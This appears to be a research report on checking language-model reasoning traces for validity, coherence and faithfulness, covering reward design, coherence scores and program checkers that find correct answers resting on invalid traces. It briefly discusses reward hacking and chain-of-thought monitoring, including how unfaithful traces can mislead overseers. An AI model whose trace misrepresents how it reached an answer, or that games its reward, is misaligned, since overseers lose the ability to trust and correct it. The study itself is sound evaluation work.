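# Checking AI reasoning traces for coherence and sound inference

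## What a reasoning trace is and what a check of it could show

A reasoning trace, which many researchers call a chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes between a question and its final answer. It may be three lines long for a school arithmetic problem, while a recent model may write tens of thousands of tokens (words and word fragments) on a hard problem. Because a trace looks like an argument, people check it for false steps and conclusions that do not follow. They also treat it as evidence of how the model got its answer and whether the model reasons well in general. A trace can be suitable for checking as an argument and still be poor evidence about the model. Its usefulness for either purpose depends partly on how models came to write such text.

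### From prompting to training

In 2022 the chain of thought was mainly a way of writing prompts. In few-shot prompting, a user puts a few solved questions before a new one and the model continues the pattern. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added the working to the solved questions. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the working states that the cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model then had to work out how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. It answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included working it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. Eight examples with working more than doubled the largest models' solve rate on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

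Wei and colleagues also tested possible sources of the gain. When the model printed a row of dots as long as the equation it needed, it solved about as many problems as it did without a chain, so extra computation alone did not explain the improvement. Asking for the chain after the answer did not help either. They then read 50 traces that ended in correct answers. In 48 of them the reasoning was logically and mathematically correct, and in the other two the model reached the answer by coincidence. They still warned that nothing guarantees a correct reasoning path, and they left open whether the network is "reasoning" at all.

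The worked examples turned out to be unnecessary. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model write out its reasoning. They then gave the question and reasoning back to the model with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" to get a final answer. With an OpenAI model of the time, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on the arithmetic set MultiArith and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, but it did not improve on commonsense questions.

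Both methods leave the model's parameters unchanged. A reasoning model, by contrast, is trained further to write a long trace before it answers, usually by reinforcement learning. This procedure samples outputs, scores them and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, the first prominent reasoning model. It averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics exam for strong high-school students, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o averaged 12%. OpenAI described the method as reinforcement learning on the chain of thought but did not publish the reward. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own reward a few months later.

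### What the reward depends on

DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes two models. The simpler one, R1-Zero, learned by reinforcement learning alone, with no human-written traces to imitate. For each question DeepSeek sampled 16 outputs, each consisting of a trace between a pair of tags and then an answer between another pair. A program gave each output an accuracy reward, by comparing the answer with the known one or running the code against test cases, and a format reward for using the tags. The two counted equally. The algorithm then compared each output's total reward $r_i$ with those of the other outputs for the same question:

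$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

The number $A_i$ is the output's advantage. Suppose an output earns one point for keeping to the format and one for a correct answer. If all 16 outputs keep to the format and 4 are correct, then four outputs score 2 and twelve score 1. The mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct output has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

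Training raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which spells out that under this kind of reward every token in an output receives the same advantage. Up to a scaling factor, output $i$ pushes the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$A_i \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})$$

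where $\pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})$ is the probability the model gives to token $t$ after the question and the earlier tokens. (The full objective also limits the size of each update and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. Neither of those depends on whether a step is true.) Nothing inside the sum distinguishes a token in a valid step from a token in a false one. A trace that blunders on line three and still lands on the right number gets +1.73 on every token, blunder included. A trace with nine impeccable lines and a slip in the tenth gets −0.58 on all ten. And if all 16 answers are right, every numerator is zero: that question then favours none of the 16 arguments over the others, however much they differ in quality.

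Answer-only training puts some indirect pressure on steps to be valid. If false steps usually lead to wrong answers, they will turn up more often in traces with negative advantages, and training will make them rarer on average. This does nothing about false steps that leave the answer intact, which a check of the answer will also miss. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) summarises an earlier comparison in which answer-only training often produced "flaky" reasoning, while supervising the steps cut trace errors substantially.

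R1, the model DeepSeek released for general use, went through more training stages than R1-Zero. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek first trained R1 on thousands of examples in a conversational, human-like style. It then added a reward for the share of words in the trace that belong to the target language, and later a safety reward that covers the trace as well as the answer. These two rewards put direct pressure on R1's traces, but they concern language and harmful content, so a trace can satisfy both with an invalid argument.

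Training can also reward individual steps. In a version described in *DeepSeekMath*, a second model scores each step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it. DeepSeek chose not to use such a model for R1-Zero because learned scorers invite reward hacking, in which output earns a high score without doing the task well. Judging by the table of recipes in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which lists mostly accuracy and format rewards, most teams that tried to replicate R1 appear to have made the same choice. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) is an exception, as it trains a verifier for mathematical proofs and rewards proof quality. Still, *SAEPO* (November 2026) describes giving all tokens the same advantage as typical of training on outcomes.

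### Which text an evaluator can obtain

DeepSeek published R1's parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run the model, read every token of its trace, and interrupt or edit the trace midway. The large American companies offer less access. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page that covers its current models, including Claude Fable 5.2, states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, and on recent models they must ask for it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide that centres on GPT-5.5, states that developers can likewise request a summary but cannot see the raw tokens. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes "thought summaries" of the same kind.

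When OpenAI released o1, it explained why it would not show users the model's raw chain of thought. It wanted to keep the option of monitoring the chain for signs of, for example, manipulation of the user. It argued that this would work only if the model was free to write the chain unaltered, so the company could not train the chain to comply with policies or please users. It did not want to show users text that had not been trained in this way. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage.

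A grade given to a summary of a reasoning trace reflects both the model that reasoned and the model that summarised. A false step may be the summariser's mistake, and a gap may be a line that the summariser cut. More worryingly, a fluent summary may hide a contradiction in the original trace. Findings about raw traces from open-weight models (those with published parameters) therefore do not automatically apply to the summaries that users of closed models see.

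### The properties a check might look for

Terms for evaluating reasoning traces are used inconsistently, and Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) wrote their survey, *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, partly to standardize them. They sort the criteria for evaluating a step into four categories: groundedness, validity, coherence and utility. (In the conference version, they call groundedness "factuality".) A step is grounded if it agrees with the information in the question. To define validity, let $P$ be the premises, meaning the facts of the question as interpreted in the trace plus any assumed background facts, and let $s_1, \dots, s_n$ be the steps. Step $s_i$ is valid if it follows from $P$ together with $s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}$, and a trace is valid if every step is. A trace is sound if it is valid and its premises are true.

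Under this definition, a step can be valid even if it follows from an earlier mistake, which matters when counting errors. If a trace has 24 where it should have 26, then "24 + 4 = 28" is a valid step with a false result. Evaluators who want to locate an error therefore usually look for the first step that commits to a false claim. The step has to commit to the claim because reasoning models often try an approach and drop it, and an attempt the trace later withdraws differs from a mistake the answer depends on.

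The term "coherence" causes the most confusion because papers define it differently. Lee and Hockenmaier call a step coherent if the earlier steps supply what it needs. For example, "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if nothing before it gives the 42. Under this definition, a trace can be valid but incoherent, since a reader may be able to derive the missing line. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) defines coherence as the absence of errors that a checker can identify in the steps, so a valid trace is always coherent. Both definitions allow a coherent trace to be invalid. In this report, local coherence means that the steps fit one another without visible gaps or contradictions, which is close to what a quick reader notices.

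Utility, or usefulness, is how much a step contributes to reaching the correct answer. Some evaluators measure it by matching the step against a known solution, others by estimating how likely the model is to reach the correct answer from that point. Faithfulness has two meanings, as Lee and Hockenmaier point out. Some writers call a text faithful when it is consistent with the question and the earlier steps, which groundedness and validity already cover. Others mean that the trace reflects what produced the answer, and this report uses the term only in that second sense. Probabilistic coherence is a property of a set of answers, not of a single argument. It requires the probabilities that a model states to agree with at least one probability distribution. For example, if a model gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.7, it must give no rain a probability of 0.3.

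An invented problem shows how easily these can differ. *A bakery fills 3 trays with a dozen rolls each, sells 10 rolls and then bakes 4 more. How many rolls does it have?* A good trace has three steps: 3 × 12 = 36, 36 − 10 = 26 and 26 + 4 = 30.

| What the model writes | Present | Absent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 trays of 12 make 48. 48 − 10 = 38. 38 + 4 = 42. | Validity | Groundedness: the question has 3 trays |
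| A dozen is 10, so 3 trays hold 30. 30 − 10 = 20. 20 + 4 = 24. | Groundedness and validity | Soundness: a dozen is 12 |
| 3 × 12 = 36. Selling 10 leaves 26. The bakery bakes fewer than it sold, so the stock cannot rise above 26. The answer is 26. | Groundedness and local coherence | Validity: the third step does not follow |
| 3 × 12 = 36. 26 + 4 = 30. | Validity | Local coherence: nothing explains the 26 |
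| 3 × 12 = 36. 36 is a square number. | Validity | Usefulness of the second step |
| 3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 10 = 24. 24 + 4 = 30. | Usefulness: the last step lands on the right answer | Validity: two slips cancel out |
| The three good steps, from a model whose training data held this problem and its answer, and which would have written 30 after any steps | Soundness | Faithfulness |
| "A note in the prompt gives the answer as 30, so it is 30," from a model that did copy the note | Faithfulness | Validity: the note could be wrong |
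| The three good steps and then, in separate replies, a probability of 0.9 that the bakery has 30 rolls and 0.3 that it does not | Soundness | Probabilistic coherence: the two add up to 1.2 |
| 3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 10 = 24. 24 + 4 = 28. In separate replies, 0.9 for 28 rolls and 0.1 for any other number | Probabilistic coherence | Validity: the second step is wrong |

The text in the row with the memorised answer is identical to that of a model that did the sums, so no reader could tell the two apart from it alone.

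### Four claims a trace might support

Someone who offers a trace as evidence may be making any of four claims, and it helps to ask which. The most modest is that the written argument is grounded, locally coherent, valid and perhaps sound. In principle, reading the trace is enough to check this. The reader can be a human expert, an LLM judge (a language model instructed to grade another model's steps) or, if the task has exact rules, a program. The reader doesn't need to know anything about the model that wrote the trace, because the verdict doesn't depend on the trace's source.

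A slightly stronger claim is that the argument supports the answer. In the bakery example, the three steps are good, but they support a different answer from the 28 the model gave. More often, the answer is right but the steps do not establish it. Tests of this claim still examine only the text, but they have to cover the inference from the last step to the answer and include traces with correct answers as well as wrong ones. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) direct their main objection at this claim in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. They argue from a survey of rigorous checks that there is a lack of evidence that the prompt and the trace lead to the solution in any logically interpretable way.

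Another claim is causal: that the model reached its answer in the way the trace describes. The trace almost certainly has some influence, because the model produces each answer token based on everything before it. The failure of Wei and colleagues' rows of dots also suggests that the content of the trace mattered to their models' scores. But the influence may not run through the argument as written. An evaluator has to test this by planting a cue in the question and checking whether the answer changes and the trace mentions the cue (a hint test), deleting or corrupting a step and watching the answer, or comparing the trace with the model's internal activations. OpenAI openly made its case for monitoring o1 conditional on this claim, writing that the hidden chain would let it "read the mind" of the model, assuming the chain is faithful and legible.

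The largest claim is that the model is a rational reasoner. Rationality is a disposition, so one trace is at most a single data point about it. Tests of this claim compare many answers to see whether the model agrees with itself across related questions, whether its probabilities cohere, and whether it still reasons well on problems unlike those it was trained on. The claim does not simply build on the others, because a model could give excellent and consistent answers after traces that no one can follow. In a mild example of this, DeepSeek found that rewarding R1 for keeping to one language made its traces more readable but slightly lowered its performance on tasks.

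## Scoring a trace for coherence

Local coherence is relatively easy to measure at scale because a program can compare the steps of a trace with one another without an answer key, an expert or access to the model. An evaluator has to choose how to split the trace into steps, what counts as coherent, how to score each step against the earlier ones and how to combine those scores into one number, and each choice can change the result.

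Many programs split a trace into steps at sentence ends or blank lines. As Lee and Hockenmaier point out, a trace's layout depends heavily on the model's training data, so the same rule can produce large steps for one model and small ones for another. A large step can hide a bad inference, because the program never compares one part of a step with another. Depending on the criterion, a step may have to share a topic with the earlier steps, avoid contradicting them, or rely only on information they contain. Readers disagree most about the last requirement, since some missing information is too obvious to state.

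The method of combining step scores can greatly change a trace's overall score. If nineteen steps score 1 and one scores 0, the mean is 0.95 and the minimum is 0. The minimum suits arguments better because one broken step can invalidate a proof. However, if the scorer wrongly fails each good step with an independent 5% probability, using the minimum will fail about 64% of flawless twenty-step traces.

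A coherence score can miss an error like the one in this example from Samineni and colleagues. A model is told that in a survey of 200 students, 40% like basketball, 30% like chess and 20% like both, and is asked how many like at least one. In its trace, the model calculates that 80 students like basketball and 60 like chess, and adds them to get 140. The lines follow one another smoothly, the arithmetic is right and no line contradicts another. But the sum counts twice the 40 students who like both, so the answer should be 100.

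*Evaluating Chain-of-Thought Reasoning through Reusability and Verifiability* (2026) required corrupted traces that still read like real attempts. Two people and a language model judged the coherence of 1,000 of them, using a definition that allowed wrong numbers and logical errors. All three agreed on 925, judging 698 of them coherent.

### Similarity between steps

The oldest of the three main families of scores uses sentence embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two lists, treated as vectors, measures how similar they are and equals 1 when they point the same way.

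Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, proposed 18 scores, many of which use embeddings. One compares each step $h_i$ with the most similar sentence $s_j$ in the question:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{1 + \max_j \cos(h_i, s_j)}{2}$$

and averages $\alpha_i$ over the steps. Another uses a classifier that estimates the probability that one sentence contradicts another. It takes the most contradictory pair of steps in the trace and subtracts that pair's probability from 1, so a single clash is enough to lower the score.

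The survey trace would probably score well on both, because its lines repeat the question's vocabulary and no two of them conflict. Comparing each line with each sentence of the question might also miss the error, because seeing that 140 is impossible requires combining the percentages with the total of 200, which the question gives in a different sentence.

To test the scores, Golovneva and colleagues planted errors in good solutions and also had experts mark errors in solutions that models had written. They used Somers' D, a rank correlation that is 1 when a score perfectly separates flawed from intact traces and 0 when the score is unrelated to whether a trace is flawed. The embedding scores reached at least 0.92 on competition mathematics with planted errors, but only 0.39 to 0.64 on GSM8K solutions written by a model. The contradiction scores reached about 0.33 and 0.35. Each figure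 is the best result over several error types, so these figures overstate how well the scores work overall. The team also found no cutoff that worked across datasets. A cutoff that caught repeated steps in one dataset would have flagged almost every trace in another, including the intact ones.

Newer work still uses both ideas. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) includes a metric that looks for contradictions between steps. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) introduce ARIA-Rubrics, six scores for models that answer questions about audio. They prompt each model to write sections headed Perception, Analysis and Reasoning before its answer. Their inter-step score is the mean of two cosine similarities, one between the embeddings of Perception and Analysis and one between those of Analysis and Reasoning. In a small study, this score had a rank correlation of 0.295 with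 human ratings of the traces, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.234). The average of all six scores had a correlation of 0.671.

The weak result is unsurprising because the cosine similarity of two sentences is the same in either order, whereas inference has a direction. For example, "it is a square, so it is a rectangle" is valid, but the reverse is not. A section that repeats the previous one word for word also gets a perfect score of 1. Li and colleagues rely on their other scores to penalise empty repetition.

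### Graphs and argument schemes

A second family of scores describes what each step does. This can be done with a graph, in which each step is a node and each edge shows how one step bears on another. The approach suits reasoning models, whose traces often backtrack. Lee and Hockenmaier warned that ordinary step scores penalise a mistake even if the model later corrects it. *CoTJudger* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5 to divide a trace into steps and label them, and when one step corrects another, it adds an edge that bypasses the mistake. It then looks for the shortest path to a correct answer that GPT-5 judges sufficient to derive that answer. On average, 78% of the steps in DeepSeek-R1's traces were off this path, compared with 33% for Gemini 3 Pro. These figures measure redundancy, and a trace with no redundant steps can still be invalid. *ThinkProbe* (Kerkouri, Hernandez and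 colleagues, 2026) builds its graphs without a text-generating model and uses them to calculate 19 metrics of features such as breadth and depth.

*TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026) labels each sentence of a reasoning trace by its role in the argument, using a scheme from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. Evidence supports a claim, a warrant links the two, backing supports the warrant, qualifiers express uncertainty and rebuttals raise exceptions. Kim and Yang add two labels from the psychology of metacognition, monitoring (such as "Wait, I need to be careful") and evaluation. A small classifier gives each sentence any labels that fit. Compared with human labels, its average F1 score (which accounts for both missed labels and false alarms, with 1 being perfect) was 0.67. Its lowest score was 0.55, on warrants, the part of an argument that matters most to whether a conclusion follows.

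The score has two parts:

$$\text{TRACE} = 0.7\,V + 0.3\,C, \qquad C = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{N_{\text{good}} - N_{\text{bad}}}{N_{\text{total}}} + 1\right)$$

$V$ is the average score of the sentences. A plain claim or piece of evidence gets 1, a hedged claim 0.5 and a pure monitoring sentence 0. $C$ depends on the transitions between neighbouring sentences. Evidence followed by a claim is a good transition, monitoring followed by a qualifier is a bad one, and many others are neutral.

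The formula is simple enough to apply to the survey problem by hand. With the labels shown, the wrong trace gets the highest score:

| Trace | Labels | $V$ | $C$ | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 like basketball. 60 like chess. So 140 like either. | evidence, evidence, claim | 1 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 80 like basketball. 60 like chess. 40 like both. So 100 like either. | evidence, evidence, evidence, claim | 1 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
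| 80 like basketball. 60 like chess. Wait, some like both. 40 like both. So 100 like either. | evidence, evidence, monitoring, evidence, claim | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The second trace scores lower than the first because it includes the fact that the first omits, and the third scores lower still because it states that the fact was missed. These short traces are an extreme case, but Kim and Yang also give a longer example. A Claude 3.7 Sonnet trace scored 0.86 on a chemistry question despite reaching the wrong answer. It built a coherent argument on a false premise about reaction speeds, and its double-checking mostly covered the half that was already correct. A hesitant trace that reached the correct psychiatric diagnosis scored 0.42. Kim and Yang state that TRACE evaluates structure, not factual correctness.

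### What a correlation with accuracy can show

The main evidence for TRACE is its correlation with accuracy. Kim and Yang ran seven models on 39 benchmarks and calculated the average accuracy and average TRACE score for each of the 273 model-benchmark pairs. The correlation was 0.74. Trace length, vocabulary variety and text predictability all had correlations with accuracy weaker than 0.25.

Part of the 0.74 correlation comes from tuning. Kim and Yang tried every combination of good and bad transitions and kept the one that correlated best with benchmark accuracy. They also chose the 0.7 weight partly for its correlation. They don't report testing the finished formula on separate benchmarks, so the correlation might well be lower on new ones.

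Average accuracy and average TRACE score could also move together because of question difficulty, even if TRACE were a poor measure of an argument's quality. Models tend to get more hard questions wrong and may also hedge more on them, which lowers their TRACE scores. Kim and Yang found correlations of 0.78 to 0.91 within each model, but this does not remove the effect of difficulty, because each model still faces both easy and hard benchmarks. Comparing models on the same questions helps more. Calculated from the paper's averages, the correlation across the seven models is about 0.9 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only about 0.3 on AIME. On AIME, DeepSeek-R1 solved 92% of the problems and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 32%, yet both averaged 0.58 on TRACE. Seven models are too few for either correlation to be precise.

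Even a perfect correlation with accuracy would not show that a score measures coherence, because accuracy depends on the final answer and coherence depends on the steps. A score that tracked accuracy exactly would give high marks to a trace that reached the correct answer only because two errors cancelled out. A better test would use only traces with correct answers, some with valid reasoning and some without, and check whether the score separates them.

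In *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on scores that predict wrong answers. They either replaced the final answer in every trace with the correct one or deleted the lines that announced it, leaving the rest unchanged. A score that depends on the reasoning should work about as well as before, but the performance of several existing scores changed substantially. The team also built its own score from surface features, such as whether hedging increases, how step lengths vary and how much vocabulary ten sampled traces share. It matched or beat the existing scores on unaltered traces, although they stress that it does not verify the steps. They did not test TRACE, but their result shows that a score can predict accuracy as well as existing scores do without checking any inferences.

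Kim and Yang's case for TRACE is stronger than the correlation alone suggests. TRACE needs no answer key, so it can be applied to open-ended questions, and anyone can see which sentences lowered the score. Scoring a trace takes only about two seconds on a single graphics processor. On open-ended mathematics prompts, TRACE picked the same winner as an LLM judge 64% of the time, but on creative writing it did no better than chance.

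The most interesting evidence for TRACE comes from training. A small model trained on GSM8K with GRPO, using rewards for accuracy, length and TRACE, solved 84.7% of the test problems, compared with 77.9% for a model trained with only the accuracy and length rewards and 74.8% for the original model. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions outside the training data, the three models scored 59.9%, 57.9% and 55.8%, respectively. This is evidence that TRACE adds a useful training signal to the other two rewards, which a correlation could not show.

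It is weaker evidence of sounder reasoning. When TRACE was the only reward, the traces shrank to a claim with minimal evidence. With a length reward added, the model wrote well-structured but irrelevant reasoning, and it needed the accuracy reward to stay on the subject. The comparison may also favour TRACE. In the run without TRACE, when all four sampled answers to a question are right, only the length reward separates them, and GRPO's normalisation magnifies even small differences in length. The model in that run may have spent many questions learning to write more. A run with only the accuracy reward would help settle this, but the reported results do not include one.

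### Errors tagged by a language model

The third family uses an LLM judge to look for specific errors. Unlike a similarity score, a judge can take the whole question into account and say what went wrong. Samineni and colleagues used this method in October 2025 to study how answer-only training affects the steps. They trained Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on GSM8K with GRPO. GPT-4o then translated each response into first-order logic, a formal notation for statements about objects and their relations, and tagged any errors:

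- A false premise misreads the question or assumes something that the question does not support.
- A false rule is a wrong operation or inference, or the omission of a necessary step.
- A calculator error is a mistake in arithmetic.
- A format error means that the final answer is not in the required box.

GPT-4o's instructions use the survey trace as an example of a false rule. They give the same tag to a correct solution that leaves out one division, but mark that solution as free of errors when it includes the division. The tag therefore covers both invalid inferences and steps left unwritten.

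A trace counts as coherent if it has no tags. The trained model's coherence was about 85% on problems that only it solved, compared with 0% for the original model. On problems that both models solved, the trained model's coherence was higher than the original's, reaching up to 96%.

The 0% follows from the definition. Samineni and colleagues count coherence only where the answer is correct, so a model that fails a problem cannot score on it, however good its steps. The jump from 0% to 85% therefore does not show whether training improved the steps on those problems. The paper also concludes that training improves local coherence without necessarily producing correct solutions. This may be true, but it needs evidence from a measure that includes wrong answers.

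The researchers also sampled up to 16 responses per problem and counted the problem as coherent if at least one correct response had no errors. This favours a model that is right more often. If half the correct responses are free of errors, a model has a 50% chance of counting as coherent on a problem with one correct response and a 94% chance with four. The effect disappears with only one response per problem, and the result was still about 85% in that case.

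The tagger, GPT-4o, was 57.8% accurate on a set labelled by people. The set had 25 responses for each type of error and 100 with none, so always answering "no errors" would have scored 50%. Some of GPT-4o's mistakes were format errors, which it often missed because the translation into logic loses the box. Those misses matter little for reasoning, but the overall accuracy doesn't show how many false premises and false rules it also missed.

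How many of the trained model's traces are clean, given that 85% pass, depends heavily on how often the tagger passes flawed ones. Suppose it passes 90% of clean traces and 80% of flawed ones, which would make it right 55% of the time on a set that is half clean. An 85% pass rate would then mean that only half of the model's traces are clean. If the tagger still passes 90% of clean traces but only 40% of flawed ones, the same pass rate means that 90% are clean. The instructions tell GPT-4o not to flag an error when in doubt, which makes the first case more likely.

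Using the same tagger for both models does not necessarily make the comparison fair. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that fluent reasoning easily sways weak judges and that polished but misleading reasoning can fool strong ones. If training made the small model's traces more fluent, GPT-4o may have missed more of their errors. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends, where possible, verifying the arithmetic, checking the proof or replaying the tool calls instead of judging plausibility.

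## Checking every step by program where the task has exact rules

When a problem comes with a complete record of its quantities and how they depend on each other, a program can check every step of a trace against it. iGSM, a benchmark of computer-generated word problems in the style of GSM8K, includes such a record for each problem. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses iGSM to measure how often a correct answer comes with a valid trace.

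### A word problem with a checker

Here is one of their examples, in slightly simpler words. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees. Each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the intestine). Each estuary has 2 walruses. Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea. How many organs does each salt marsh have?

All iGSM arithmetic is modulo 23, which means that only the remainder after division by 23 counts and every number stays between 0 and 22. The correct trace gives each quantity a one-letter name and works through them in order:

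| Quantity that the line defines | Inputs it should use | Value modulo 23 |
|---|---|---|
| $w$, ilea in each manatee | the number 18 | 18 |
| $A$, manatees in each salt marsh | 3 and $w$ | 3 + 18 = 21 |
| $Q$, salivary glands in each manatee | $A$ | 21 |
| $m$, organs in each manatee | $Q$ and $w$ | 21 + 18 = 39, which leaves 16 |
| $z$, organs in each salt marsh | $A$ and $m$ | 21 × 16 = 336, which leaves 14 |

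The answer is 14. The walruses are a distraction, and the problem never mentions $m$, so the solver has to see that a manatee's organs are its ilea plus its salivary glands.

The checker runs four tests. The trace must define every name before using it, each line must use exactly the inputs in the middle column, the arithmetic must be right modulo 23, and the trace must end by defining the quantity in the question. A trace that gives 21 × 16 as 15 fails the arithmetic test. A subtler error is to calculate $m$ as $A + w$ instead of $Q + w$. Because $A$ and $Q$ are both 21, the line still gives 16 and the answer is still 14. But $A$ counts the manatees in a marsh, not the organs in a manatee, so the line fails the input test.

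This test is stricter than ordinary validity. The problem states that $A$ and $Q$ are equal, so a reasoner could validly substitute one for the other and reach $m = A + w$, but the checker rejects that line because it compares names, not values. The checker is also too lenient in one respect, because it does not check how a line combines its inputs. In one trace, the last line multiplied the number of crocodiles by the number of bones in a lizard, and the number of lizards by the number of bones in a crocodile. The trace passed because the line used the right six quantities and calculated correctly with them, but its answer was 22 and the correct answer was 20.

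### How correct answers survive invalid traces

Puduppully and colleagues trained a model with 124 million parameters from scratch, using only valid traces for problems of up to 15 operations. They tested it on 4,096 problems at each of several lengths. At 15 operations, it got 98.8% of the answers right, and only 0.5% of those correct answers had invalid traces. At 20 operations, accuracy was 83.3%, and 7.5% of the correct answers had invalid traces. On the hardest problems, with 23 operations, accuracy was 58.0%, and 31.6% of the correct answers (750 of 2,376) had invalid traces.

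Of those 750 traces, 366 had a fault that a reader could find without looking at the problem, usually an undefined symbol or some other text that the checker could not parse. None had an arithmetic error. The other 384 passed every test of form and arithmetic and failed only when the checker compared them with the problem. In 377 of these, a line used the wrong inputs, and the answer survived in one of four ways:

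| What happened to the error | Traces |
|---|---|
| The wrong input or result had the same value as the right one | 234 |
| A later step multiplied the wrong value by zero | 119 |
| The wrong value reached the answer, which came out right anyway | 20 |
| No later step used the wrong value | 4 |

iGSM makes such escapes unusually easy. With only 23 possible values, two quantities often match by chance, and a single zero wipes out whatever it multiplies. About 15% of the problems have 0 as their answer. The 31.6% also depends on how strict the checker is. If it accepted inputs and results with the right value, the share could fall to as little as 21.7%.

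The model's training matters too. Ye and colleagues, who created iGSM, reported a model that gave a correct answer with a valid trace on 76.8% of the 23-operation problems, compared with 39.7% for Puduppully and colleagues' model. Ye and colleagues' model therefore gave a correct answer with an invalid trace on at most 23.2% of the problems. Puduppully and colleagues also tried training for twice as long, but this barely changed their figures.

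The steep rise with length is therefore better evidence than the exact percentage it reaches. The checker's verdict also still helps predict whether the answer is correct. On the 23-operation problems, about 94% of the valid traces led to a correct answer, compared with 32% of the invalid ones.

The checker also helped test a claim about planning. Ye and colleagues had observed that their models calculated only the quantities a question needed, and took this as a sign that the models planned ahead. But every training question asked about the last quantity in the chain of dependencies, so a model that had only learned to work towards the last quantity would produce the same traces. Puduppully and colleagues kept the text of each problem and asked about a different quantity. In the manatee problem, for example, a question about salivary glands would make $m$ and $z$ unnecessary. On 20-operation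 problems, the share of correct answers with unnecessary lines rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and most of the extra lines were steps towards the quantity in the original question. Most traces still had no extra lines, so the model evidently does respond to the question, but part of what looked like planning came from training on questions that always asked about the last quantity.

### Training on traces that make no sense

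If a trace helps because it works through the problem, training on nonsensical traces should remove the benefit. Puduppully and colleagues tried two kinds. In one, they gave each training problem the trace of an unrelated problem but kept its own correct answer. In the other, they took the first sentences of the correct trace and put their tokens in random order, leaving the later sentences intact. No trace from any of the resulting models passed the checker. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

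| Traces in training | 1–15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Swapped with another problem's | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The model with swapped traces scored 81.7%, lower than a model that wrote no trace. Short problems raised both averages, and a model can apparently solve these without writing anything useful. The model with swapped traces correctly answered nearly every problem of up to four operations but only a fifth of those with 15. Beyond the training range, it did little better than a program that always answers 0, which would score about 15%.

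Shuffling gives stronger evidence that an invalid trace can help. With 30% of the sentences shuffled, the model solved 74.9% of the 15-operation problems, three times as many as the model without traces. The content may still matter, because the shuffled block contains the names and numbers, and the sentences after it are still in order. The model may work out the first few quantities internally and then rely on the ordered sentences for the rest. That would explain why light shuffling doesn't lower accuracy and heavier shuffling lowers it most on long problems.

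### Search traces in mazes

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) had already run a similar experiment with mazes and got a more surprising result. Their models, with about 380 million parameters, learned to write out a search by A\*, a standard pathfinding algorithm, and then give a path through a 30 × 30 grid.

A\* keeps an open list of cells that it has found but not yet explored from, and a closed list of cells that it has dealt with. It scores each cell $n$ by

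$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of steps from the start and $h(n)$ is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. It repeatedly closes the open cell with the lowest score and adds that cell's free neighbours to the open list. Once it closes the goal, it reads off the path. Suppose the start is (4, 4) and the goal is (6, 7). The neighbouring cell (5, 4) is one step from the start and 1 + 3 = 4 from the goal, so the trace records "create 5 4 c1 c4". If the algorithm later explores from that cell, the trace records "close 5 4 c1 c4".

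The validator replays these operations and stops at the first illegal one. A trace fails if it creates a cell inside a wall or not next to the cell it has just closed, or if it closes a cell that is not on the open list. It also fails if it never reaches the goal, or if the model's final path differs from the one the search found. In about 8% of one model's responses, the search was legal but the model then gave a different path. The validator does not appear to test whether the model always closes the cell with the lowest score, so a trace can pass without following the rule that makes A\* efficient.

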